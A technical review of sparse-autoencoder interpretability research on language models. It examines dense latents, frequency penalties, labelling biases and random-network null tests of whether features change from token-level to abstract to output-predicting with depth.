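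For 11 pairs in layers 12 to 17, the judge was undecided in only 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text as the prompt, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. This is consistent with the latents tracking whichever topic is active. The results don't rule out that the latents have some general meaning that is hard to describe. A method that sorts latents by subject would work poorly on either kind.

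Nullspace latents affect the output indirectly. The model normalizes its final vector before scoring tokens, so adding length in a direction that the output matrix ignores shrinks the useful part. If the useful part has length 3 and a perpendicular ignored part has length 4, the whole vector has length 5, and the useful part has length 0.6 after normalization. Without the ignored part, it would have length 1, so the scores would be further apart and the prediction more confident.

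The experiments agree with this account for one pair of latents at layer 25. Removing the pair made predictions more confident, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalization fixed. Other nullspace latents had little effect, so the class may contain signals with different functions. Searching for output-predicting latents only by the tokens their decoder vectors promote would probably miss even the layer 25 pair, because the tokens it promotes are mostly meaningless.

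Alphabet latents are much easier to recognize from their output. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it most affects start with R. The researchers found 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, but only 21 were dense. Others were narrower, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that fired on 0.6% of tokens. The researchers attribute this range of firing rates to feature splitting, so an SAE's width might affect how many alphabet latents count as dense.

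The last class is smaller than earlier work suggests. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with the directions along which the vectors vary most. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found this only partly true. One pair of opposite latents usually accounted for most of the top direction, and the other dense latents aligned with it only weakly.

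### Do dense latents form three stages?

The classes appear in an order much like the early, middle and late division. The researchers also compared the dense subspaces at different layers, using latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. For each pair of layers, they took the median angle between the two subspaces. They describe three groups of layers: 0–4, 10–22 and the last few. Within the first two groups, the subspaces largely overlapped.

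This is some of the best SAE evidence for stages, because it depends on the directions of the latents rather than on labels. But layers 5–9 belong to none of the three groups, so the first change may be spread over several layers. The researchers also did not test other groupings.

They compared the dense subspaces with those of 100 random non-dense latents per layer, which were nearly perpendicular at every pair of layers. This shows that the overlap between dense subspaces isn't accidental, but not that dense latents persist more than sparse ones, because the random samples would rarely include matching latents. Even if every latent had an exact copy in the next layer, two independent samples of 100 from about 16,000 would contain only 0.6 matching pairs on average.

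The number of dense latents does not follow the three groups closely. It was steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. In layers 0–4, the number of latents firing just above 5% and 10% of the time spiked, but not the number firing above 20% or 30%. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues attribute these spikes to variation in SAE training. The uneven L0 of the standard Gemma Scope set in these layers could be one source, since doubling L0 doubles the average firing frequency, which could push many latents over the 10% threshold.

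The tests may also favor particular depths. The nullspace and alphabet tests use the output matrix, so they work best where the vectors are already in the output's coordinates. A latent passes the context-binding test only if steering it changes the topic of the generated text, which might be easier in the middle of the network. An early latent could therefore fail a test even if its role is similar to that of a later latent that passes.

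The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents, so the apparent order of the six classes could still change. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also acknowledge that even where the dense directions are real, the latents may be combinations of them, and that their interpretations come mainly from JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with one width and one sparsity setting at each layer.

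### Training dense latents away

A few months before Sun, Stolfo and colleagues published their results, Smith and colleagues had proposed a way to get rid of dense latents. They added a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. Up to a constant, the new penalty is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{\omega} \right)$$

where $\omega$ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. If $\omega$ is 0.1, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens costs 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, four times as much as before. A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1% more.

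The SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents but slightly increased reconstruction error. Average interpretability showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but it tended to improve when latents were weighted by how often they fired.

Smith and colleagues show the problem with weighting latents equally. They imagine an SAE in which most latents detect particular two-token sequences, while a few dense, uninterpretable latents reconstruct the whole vector. This SAE would get an excellent average interpretability score even though its readable latents contributed nothing to the reconstruction. If every layer had such an SAE, a depth profile that counted latents equally would show token-level features throughout the model.

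The researchers were unsure whether removing dense latents was a good idea. They noted that the latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had interpreted, and that the penalty might just split them into several rarer latents that were equally hard to interpret. Training can reduce the penalty by making this split. With $\omega$ at 0.1, six latents that each fire on 5% of tokens have a total penalty of 0.45, compared with 1.2 for one that fires on 30%.

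The two results are compatible, although Sun, Stolfo and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to such penalties. The removal test shows that the activations contain something that SAEs tend to represent with dense latents. An SAE trained with the penalty can reconstruct the activations nearly as well without dense latents. Density therefore depends partly on the dictionary, even when the signal comes from the model.

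Google DeepMind then used a frequency penalty for all of Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Among the remaining latents, more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the SAEs also use a "Matryoshka" loss, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on their own. The forum post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* recommends this design for finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech, which absorption tends to break up in standard SAEs. For a concept that applies to more than 10% of tokens, the Matryoshka loss may therefore encourage a single latent while the frequency penalty discourages it.

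*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* adds a small linear channel alongside the SAE to carry the dense signal, much as Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table for the current token. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a channel with 24 dimensions reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Probes that used only a few latents also became more accurate. This supports the view that much of the dense signal lies in a few directions and fits poorly into a sparse dictionary.

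### Would a profile change without dense latents?

No one appears to have published a comparison of how feature types vary with depth with and without dense latents. Gemma Scope 2 makes this comparison easier, but McDougall and colleagues don't report feature types by depth. Comparing Gemma Scope 2's SAEs with those in the original Gemma Scope wouldn't isolate the effect of dense latents, because the two sets cover different models and their training differs in other ways.

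The likely effect of dense latents on a profile depends on how the profile summarizes latents. If it counts every latent equally, dense latents are very unlikely to explain large changes in it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues' figures imply about 105 dense latents at layer 25, or 0.6% of the dictionary, so removing them would change the share of any feature type by less than one percentage point.

Averages can be more sensitive to dense latents. In the SAE with 100 dense latents, suppose each one fires on 10,000 token types and every other latent fires on 30. The average is then 91 types instead of 30, so 0.6% of the latents could make a layer look three times as broad. Token entropy is much less sensitive. If the dense latents average 12 bits and the rest average 3 bits, the overall average is 3.05 bits.

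Profiles weighted by activity could change the most, especially near the output. The 21 dense alphabet latents at layer 25 make up 0.13% of the dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues list seven of these as dense, and those seven fire on about 14% of tokens on average. If the other 14 fire about as often, about three alphabet latents are active on a typical token, which would be about 4% of all activations at an L0 of 70. This output-related class would then have a share more than 30 times larger by activity than by count.

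Researchers could test directly whether dense latents shape the pattern by calculating each layer's profile with and without the latents that fire more than 10% of the time. They could do this with existing SAEs, but it wouldn't show whether the sparse latents would change if the dense ones were gone. To find that out, they could train new SAEs with a frequency penalty or a dense channel.

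## Can the way features are described create the pattern?

A latent might fire on the word "New" and raise the score of "York". Researchers would call it a token detector if they looked at the text that activates it, and an output predictor if they looked at its decoder vector. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues describe is similar. If researchers favor the first description in early layers and the second in late ones, they will find a division by depth even if every layer has the same latents.

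### When depth decides the label

Something similar happened in the paper by Elhage and colleagues that made the three-part division well known. They describe neurons that fire on one token and promote a particular next one, such as a neuron that fires on "st" and promotes "rag". In a caption, they write that such neurons, when they occur late in the network, "can be interpreted as decoding a word" into its tokens. Depth is therefore part of the reason for calling them output neurons, so they aren't independent evidence that output neurons are found late.

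Depth is still a reasonable clue to what a single neuron does. By the last layers, the model may already represent the word "stragglers", so a neuron there that predicts "rag" after "st" could be spelling out that word. A first-layer neuron has no such representation, so it would more likely reflect how often "rag" follows "st". But researchers can distinguish the two without using depth. A neuron that spells out "stragglers" should fire on "st" only when that word is coming, while one that has learned a common token pair should fire on every "st".

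The people describing the neurons probably also knew which layer each one came from. In the readability test, the team hid which model a neuron belonged to, but it doesn't mention hiding the layer in its informal survey of neurons at different depths. Someone who expects abstract features in the middle could easily describe an ambiguous neuron differently at layer 3 than at layer 30.

### Scores for input and output

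Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent an input score and an output score. They tested 100 random latents per layer from the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder vector promotes most according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured roughly how much the probability of the best-ranked listed token rose.

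In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the opposite was true. In the layers between, both scores were low. This looks like a three-part division, although the middle part covers only about four of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

One of their examples shows a problem with the early part of the pattern. A latent at layer 8 fires on "primary", and its listed tokens are all variants of that word, so its input score is 0.82. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The latent clearly affects the output, but its output score is only 0.000005 because the score is based on the top listed tokens, which don't include "school".

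The "New" latent could get opposite scores in the same way. In an early layer, it might write something close to "New", which later layers would turn into "York", giving it a high input score and a low output score. In a late layer, it might write "York" directly, and the scores would be reversed. The real difference between these two latents is where the model converts "New" into "York". But both fire on the same word and lead to the same prediction, so calling one a token feature and the other a prediction feature exaggerates the difference.

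The middle part is even harder to interpret, because it consists of latents that score low on both tests. Arad and colleagues suggest that these latents have intermediate roles. They might score low because they are abstract, or because the lens fails to decode the directions they write in.

The logit lens does seem to work differently at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in the models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), its top tokens in early layers came mostly from outside the 1,000 most frequent. The researchers think this is because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top 1,000, so an unreliable reading usually picks one of them. With the tuned lens, frequent tokens ranked at the top in early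 layers instead.

These two studies decoded whole residual-stream vectors, but the same problem affects descriptions of latents. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to describe latents from their logit-lens tokens. The descriptions matched the latents' effects on generated text less well in early layers than in later ones. Labels based on the lens therefore make output-predicting features easier to find near the end of the model, while labels based on activating text can miss them in any layer.

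### Comparing what a latent reads and writes

Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng used no text at all for their labels in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They compared each latent's weights with the model's own token matrices. If latent $i$ has encoder vector $r_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and token $t$ has embedding $e_t$ and unembedding $u_t$, the two scores are

$$I_i(t) = r_i \cdot e_t, \qquad O_i(t) = \text{Norm}(d_i) \cdot u_t$$

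Norm is the normalization the model applies before it scores tokens. The first score, the encoder–embedding projection, estimates which input tokens activate the latent. The second, the decoder–unembedding projection, estimates which output tokens it promotes. A latent that activates on "New" and promotes "York" can score highly for "New" on the first and "York" on the second, so its description can include both.

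They then looked for latents whose top tokens belong together. They call these latents "semantic", but "token-aligned" is more accurate, because the test favors variants of a single word. A latent has to pass three criteria:

- Its top ten tokens have similar spellings. For each pair, the similarity is one minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer token, so "http" and "https" score 0.8.
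- The embeddings of its top ten tokens have a high average cosine similarity.
- Its scores are concentrated on a few tokens, so that the entropy over its top 100 is low.

A latent that promotes "York", "Jersey", "Orleans" and "Zealand" after "New" makes sensible predictions but could fail the spelling criterion. The method therefore probably misses some output-predicting latents as well as many abstract ones.

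Liu and Deng chose these criteria from 23 candidates, partly because they were only moderately correlated. They set each decoder-side cutoff at the median of the layer two thirds of the way through the model (layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B). For the encoder side, they used an early layer, such as layer 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then applied the same cutoffs to every other layer.

This calibration partly determines the level of the curves, so the shape of each curve is more informative. At the chosen layer, each criterion passes about half of the latents in any model. The average decoder-side pass rates (24% in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B) therefore don't show that the models have similar numbers of token-aligned latents.

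In both Gemma models, the decoder-side pass rate was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The encoder-side rate had a similar U-shape. In Llama, however, the decoder-side rate started near zero and climbed to over 50% at the last layer, while the encoder-side rate started very high and became negligible after the first third of the layers. The two curves crossed at layer 11 of 32, where both were below 1%.

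Llama's curves support a change from reading input tokens to predicting output tokens, but not a middle stage with its own type of feature. The decoder-side curve rises steadily. The region where both curves are low contains latents that failed these tests, but failing them doesn't show what the latents represent.

### How much the cutoffs matter

The researchers tested their cutoffs by moving all three together from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the calibration layer. This greatly changed the average pass rate, which fell from 50% with the loosest cutoffs to 10% with the strictest on the decoder side of Gemma-2-2B. The order of the layers changed much less. On the decoder side, the rank correlation with the original profile was at least 0.95 in all three models. The encoder side was less stable, with minimums of 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.79 in Llama.

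This test also doesn't address a weakness on the encoder side. If a latent's top 100 scores are all equal, their entropy is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6052$, the highest possible value. The original cutoff was 4.6048 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.6050 for Gemma-2-9B, so the third criterion separates almost equal scores from very slightly less equal ones. The result also depends on the length of the encoder vector, which the method doesn't normalize. When scores are this close to equal, doubling the vector's length roughly quadruples the gap between the entropy and its maximum. If encoder vectors get longer or shorter with depth, the pass rate could change even if the latents respond to the same tokens.

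A blinded check supports the labels. For eight layers of each model and projection, Llama-3-70B-Instruct classified whether a latent's top five tokens shared one meaning, without access to the labels, for 1,000 latents that had passed all three criteria and 1,000 that had failed all three. Its answers agreed well with the labels (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the sample left out latents that passed only one or two criteria, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The check also tested only whether the tokens belong together, not whether a latent detects or predicts them.

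### Why the two sides agree in Gemma

Gemma-2 uses tied embeddings, so $u_t = e_t$ for every token. If we ignore the learned weights in the final normalization, both scores compare a latent's vector with the same token vectors. If the latent's encoder and decoder vectors also point the same way, the two scores rank the tokens identically, so the top ten tokens and their similarities in spelling and embedding are the same. Only the entropy can differ, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

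In practice, the encoder and decoder vectors are only partly aligned. If their cosine similarity is $c$, the encoder vector, scaled to length 1, is

$$\hat r_i = c\,\hat d_i + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;n_i$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the decoder vector at length 1 and $n_i$ is a perpendicular direction, also of length 1. With tied embeddings, the input score is then

$$\hat r_i \cdot e_t = c\,(\hat d_i \cdot e_t) + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;(n_i \cdot e_t)$$

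The first part is the output score multiplied by a constant, and the second is new information. In Gemma-2-9B, $c$ averages about 0.8 but drops to about 0.55 in early layers, so the alignment is weakest where the interpretation matters most.

Even a cosine similarity of 0.55 between the encoder and decoder vectors can be enough to produce the same top tokens. Suppose a decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the embedding of "York". The part of the encoder vector that lies along the decoder vector contributes $0.55 \times 0.5 \approx 0.28$ to the encoder vector's similarity with "York". If the perpendicular part points in a random direction, it typically changes that by less than 0.02, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. "York" would therefore probably stay near the top of both vectors' token lists.

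Dooms and Wilhelm's results suggest that an SAE needs latents that reconstruct the current token's trace in the residual stream. In Gemma, a latent that detects "York" and writes back something close to its embedding also counts as promoting "York" in the decoder–unembedding projection. So the left side of the U, which covers Gemma's early layers, probably consists mostly of latents that recognize input tokens. It isn't good evidence that early layers predict the output, or that the same type of feature disappears in the middle layers and returns at the end.

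Llama fits this explanation because it has separate input and output embeddings and its SAEs' encoder and decoder vectors are less aligned. An early latent can write the input embedding of "York" without promoting "York" in the output. The same reasoning suggests that Arad and colleagues' input score would be lower in Llama's early layers, since that score counts a latent as input-related only if the output matrix returns the words that activate the latent.

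But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tying embeddings. The Llama SAEs are twice as wide as those for Gemma-2-9B and were trained with a different recipe, and the models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether they tie their embeddings, using SAEs trained with the same recipe.

### What happens when researchers remove the latents

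Liu and Deng tested whether token-aligned latents affect the output by setting them to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested up to 100 latents at each of eight layers per model, on the text where each latent fires most strongly. They measured how much the score of the latent's top output token changed, and compared this with the change from zeroing a latent that had failed all three criteria. The token-aligned latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Its median effect was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent.

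The comparison favored the token-aligned latents in two ways. First, the researchers measured how removing each latent affected the token-aligned latent's own top token, to which the other latent may have no connection. Second, they matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not how strongly the latents fired. The token-aligned latent was at its peak, so removing it probably subtracted a larger vector. Removing token-aligned latents also changed the whole output distribution much more, but that measure avoids only the first problem.

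The results by depth are more useful. These are the medians for token-aligned latents in Gemma-2-9B:

| Layer | Change in top token's score | Change in output distribution (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.016 |
| 15 | 1.19 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.023 |
| 25 | 1.23 | 0.052 |
| 30 | 2.13 | 0.101 |
| 35 | 3.46 | 0.231 |
| 40 | 7.13 | 0.378 |

The effects are fairly similar up to layer 25 and then rise steeply, rather than following the U-shape. Gemma's late token-aligned latents therefore affect the output much more than its early ones do. Part of this rise may occur because later latents have fewer layers after them to counteract the change. The rise still supports an output-predicting role for late layers, and it distinguishes early from late token-aligned latents, which look alike in the decoder–unembedding projection.

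An effect of 1.36 at layer 5 is compatible with Arad and colleagues' output scores near zero. A change of 1.36 in a token's score multiplies its odds by about four, so a token with a probability of one in a million would rise to about four in a million, which is still close to zero.

Removing a latent tests only what it writes, as the researchers point out, so it can't confirm that an encoder vector recognizes particular input tokens. The Llama removals also started at layer 16, so the evidence for the early part of the Llama result comes from the weights and the language model's judgments of the token lists.

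### Latents that don't fit the categories

Some latents may matter mostly for attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, and the match determines where it takes information from. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder vector by the next layer's query and key matrices and calculated how strongly latent $i$ would attend to latent $j$:

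$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

A latent counted as a "query specialist" if at least one head would give 95% of its attention to only ten latents. Averaged over layers, 54% of latents qualified in Gemma-2-9B, 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares are hard to interpret because the calculation divides attention among all latents in the dictionary, while only a small fraction are active on any real token. But in 93–100% of pairs, removing the specialist changed the head's attention more than removing the comparison latent did.

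On average, these attention scores were strongest in the middle layers of all three models. In both Gemma models, token-aligned latents also tended to contribute less to attention than other latents. Some middle-layer latents that look abstract because they match no token may therefore help determine which tokens the model attends to. A researcher whose only categories are token-level, abstract and output-predicting will probably classify these latents as abstract.

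Other latents would fit more than one category. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared text-based and lens-based descriptions for 100 Gemma Scope latents whose descriptions had passed their tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the lens-based description was a broader version of the same concept. For another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. In one of the paper's examples, a latent fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". This latent is both abstract and output-predicting, so a study that allows one label per latent would have to leave out one of the two.

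### What the strongest examples leave out

Labels based on activating text usually come from the examples that activate a latent most strongly. A latent might fire strongly on "Paris" and weakly on every other European capital. Its top 20 examples might then all contain "Paris", so it would look token-level. If a latent at a deeper layer fired equally strongly on all the same capitals, its top examples would include many of them, and it would look more abstract. A depth profile could therefore show a change in feature type when only the distribution of activation strengths had changed.

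The choice of text also affects how a feature is described. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in BERT's last layer. They drew the sentences from four datasets. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each neuron showed an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

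Random directions in BERT's vector space looked just as meaningful as its neurons. Both annotators found a pattern for 82% of the random directions and 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction have something in common. Heap and colleagues later found a related problem with automatic interpretability scores for SAEs on random transformers.

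This illusion makes individual labels less reliable, but it doesn't obviously create a trend with depth. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and thought the illusion occurred there too. The illusion would have to favor different types of feature at different layers to produce an early, middle and late division, and they didn't test for that. The size of the effect may also differ for SAE latents, which are trained to be sparse, unlike BERT's neurons.

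Text-based labels can also miss latents entirely. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of latents looked "dead", meaning that nothing in the dataset had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate a sample of these latents with prompts based on the tokens they promote. This worked for 62% of the dead residual-stream latents and 9% of those from MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. Many of the missing latents may therefore be token-level, and leaving them out could make a layer look more abstract than it is. The researchers didn't report how the latents they activated were spread across layers.

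### Better ways to describe latents

One remedy is to describe a latent by both the text that activates it and its effect on the model's output. In addition to activating text and logit-lens tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the latent. This third method runs the rest of the model, so it would probably find "school" for the "primary" latent. They tested whether each description could predict what activates the latent and what text the model writes when the latent is amplified. Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the first test, and output-based ones usually did better on the second. For Gemma-2, combining them improved both results by 6–10% over the best single method.

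Combined descriptions have limits. The output-based part can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so it would be poor at describing the latents that track position in a text. Researchers still have to decide which type the "New" latent belongs to, or count it as both.

Researchers can also withhold information that might influence the labels. In *Beyond Token Scale*, a language model sorted latents into surface patterns and concepts without being given the type of SAE, the latent's number or its activation values. It classified 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each of several SAEs, and the total included those that fit neither label.

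In layer 21 of a Qwen model, concepts made up 17.2% of the latents in an ordinary SAE, which represents one token at a time, and 34.8% in an SAE trained on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. The share of abstract latents at one depth therefore doubled without any change in the model. The count covered only that layer, so it doesn't show how the share varies with depth, and it still relied on strong activations.

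The same researchers tested some labels by rewriting the text. For each SAE, they chose the latent that best detected backtracking, in which a text revises an earlier plan. They then removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan. The ordinary SAE's latent detected fewer than 5% of the rewritten passages, while the passage-level SAE's latent detected 66%. The test was especially hard for the token-level SAEs because the researchers had deliberately removed words that their latents responded to. The result still agrees with the earlier token-insertion tests, in which a few words activated many supposed reasoning latents.

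A similar census at every layer would be a fairer test of the three-part division. With 1,000 latents per layer and a concept share of around 17%, a difference of more than about three percentage points between two layers would be larger than sampling error. The judges should see the activating text and the effects on the output separately, without the layer number, and be free to choose several types or none. They might still infer the layer, because lists of logit-lens tokens are often garbled in some layers and clear in others. Researchers could check for this by asking the judges to guess each latent's layer.

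## Does the pattern disappear in networks that have learned nothing?

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a null model. If SAEs trained on it still find token-level latents in early layers and abstract ones in later layers, that pattern must come from the architecture, the text or the SAEs. If the random network has all or part of the trained network's depth profile, researchers can't attribute the shared part to learning.

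*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. A standard analysis still found spots in its brain that seemed to track emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of spots tested. The paper gives a similar example from BERT. Even when the model's weights are random, a simple probe can use its vectors to predict, to some extent, whether a film review is positive. This works because the vectors still carry information about which words are in the review, and a word like "terrible" suggests that the review is negative.

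Each null model removes something different. Randomizing every weight removes all learning. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest shows whether a property was already in the embeddings. Randomizing a single block of layers shows whether the property depends on that block.

### Trained and random versions of Pythia

The best-known test of this kind for SAEs is by Heap and colleagues. An early version had the title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, while the revised title makes a narrower claim about metrics. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

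- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step 0:** the model's actual starting weights, before any training.
- **Fully randomized:** every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained one.
- **Randomized except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random vector for each token every time it appears, so that "cat" never has the same embedding twice.

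They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual stream, at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions. They then scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE with a method called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a latent's strongest examples and writes an explanation, such as "the word 'security'". The model then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens really activated the latent. The score is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

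In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored worse relative to the trained ones, which may explain why Bricken and colleagues found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

In the models with 70 to 410 million parameters, scores fell with depth in both trained and random networks. Since this fall can happen without any learned abstraction, seeing it in a trained network isn't enough to conclude that deeper features are harder to explain because they are more abstract.

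Other metrics separate trained and random networks better. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. The SAEs from the trained model were clearly better at isolating known concepts in a few latents, but only slightly better on automatic interpretability. The comparison covered only one layer, so it can't show how the difference changes with depth.

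### Token entropy rises only in the trained network

The most important result for the division by depth concerns token entropy, which is low when a latent fires on one token and high when it fires on many. Entropy rose across the layers in the trained models but stayed low in the randomized ones, so most of the randomized models' deep latents still fired on only one or a few tokens.

Heap and colleagues also published details of two randomly chosen latents per layer for each version of Pythia-6.9B. The table averages these over pairs of layers. The entropies are apparently scaled to a maximum of 1, and the "random" columns combine the three randomized versions.

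| Layers | Entropy, trained | Entropy, random | Entropy, noise | Score, trained | Score, random | Score, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 8 and 12 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 16 and 20 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 24 and 28 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

Each value in the trained and noise columns is an average over only four latents, so small differences mean little. The apparent jump between the second and third rows isn't good evidence of a stage boundary, because the two latents from layer 12 had entropies of 0.16 and 0.44. SAEs at every fourth layer also couldn't locate a boundary precisely.

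High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents something abstract. The noise control's latents have high entropy at every depth, but they represent nothing abstract and fire on many tokens because the tokens have no stable identity. By the later layers, the trained network's latents reach about the same entropy as the noise, so part of their rise could come from latents that are hard to explain. One of the trained network's latents at layer 24 had an entropy of 0.74 but a score of only 0.70, and its explanation was a vague description of word endings.

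Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against score for each latent. In the randomized networks, latents that fired on more tokens usually had worse explanations. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high scores. One at layer 16 fired on numbers, mostly house numbers in European addresses, with an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. A latent at layer 24 of a fully randomized network also scored 0.96, but it fired only on "vegetables" and had an entropy of zero.

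This is good evidence that training the network moves deeper latents away from single tokens. The SAEs had the same design and sparsity in every version, so the SAE training recipe can't produce the rise by itself. It could still exaggerate the rise if it distorts a trained network's vectors in ways it doesn't distort a random network's. For example, if training the network increases the number of active features in the middle layers, 32 latents might be too few there, and the SAE would mix features together. Comparing with a random network can't rule this out, because the problem would exist only in the trained one.

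The result also doesn't show that there are three stages, since entropy could rise even if the change were entirely gradual. And because entropy measures only what activates a latent, it can't show whether late latents predict the output.

### Why random networks have readable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they tested with toy models. In the first, the input is already a sparse mixture of features, and random layers preserve it. Suppose a vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists a few active features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

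$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can find them again. The second explanation is that random layers create sparse structure of their own. When the researchers passed word vectors or pure noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in a full transformer.

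Neither explanation accounts for why the latents stay tied to the *current* token, but random attention probably doesn't mix in much context. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens with unrelated vectors of length 1, the average of those vectors has a length of about 0.1. The residual stream also carries the token's own vector forward, and a random MLP applies the same function at every position. The vectors for two occurrences of "vegetables" should therefore stay close through many layers.

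Trained embeddings can encode a token's meaning as well as its identity. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) tested 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, each with 50 example words. They used only the sign (positive or negative) of each number in a token's vector. In Gemma 3-4B, the embedding matrix alone separated the words in a category from the rest of the vocabulary almost perfectly (average AUC 0.9996, compared with 0.9989 at layer 26).

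A latent for animal words in the middle of a network is therefore weak evidence that the earlier layers built an abstract concept. The right comparison for such latents is the version of Pythia with random layers and trained embeddings, although its embeddings have learned something. Its entropy also didn't rise with depth, so trained embeddings aren't enough to produce the shift.

### Random dictionaries on a trained model

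*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. It first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

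On real language models, they compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones. One keeps its decoder vectors fixed at random values ("frozen decoder"), and another does the same with its encoder vectors ("frozen encoder"). The third lets each decoder vector move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more ("soft-frozen decoder"). These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

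| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

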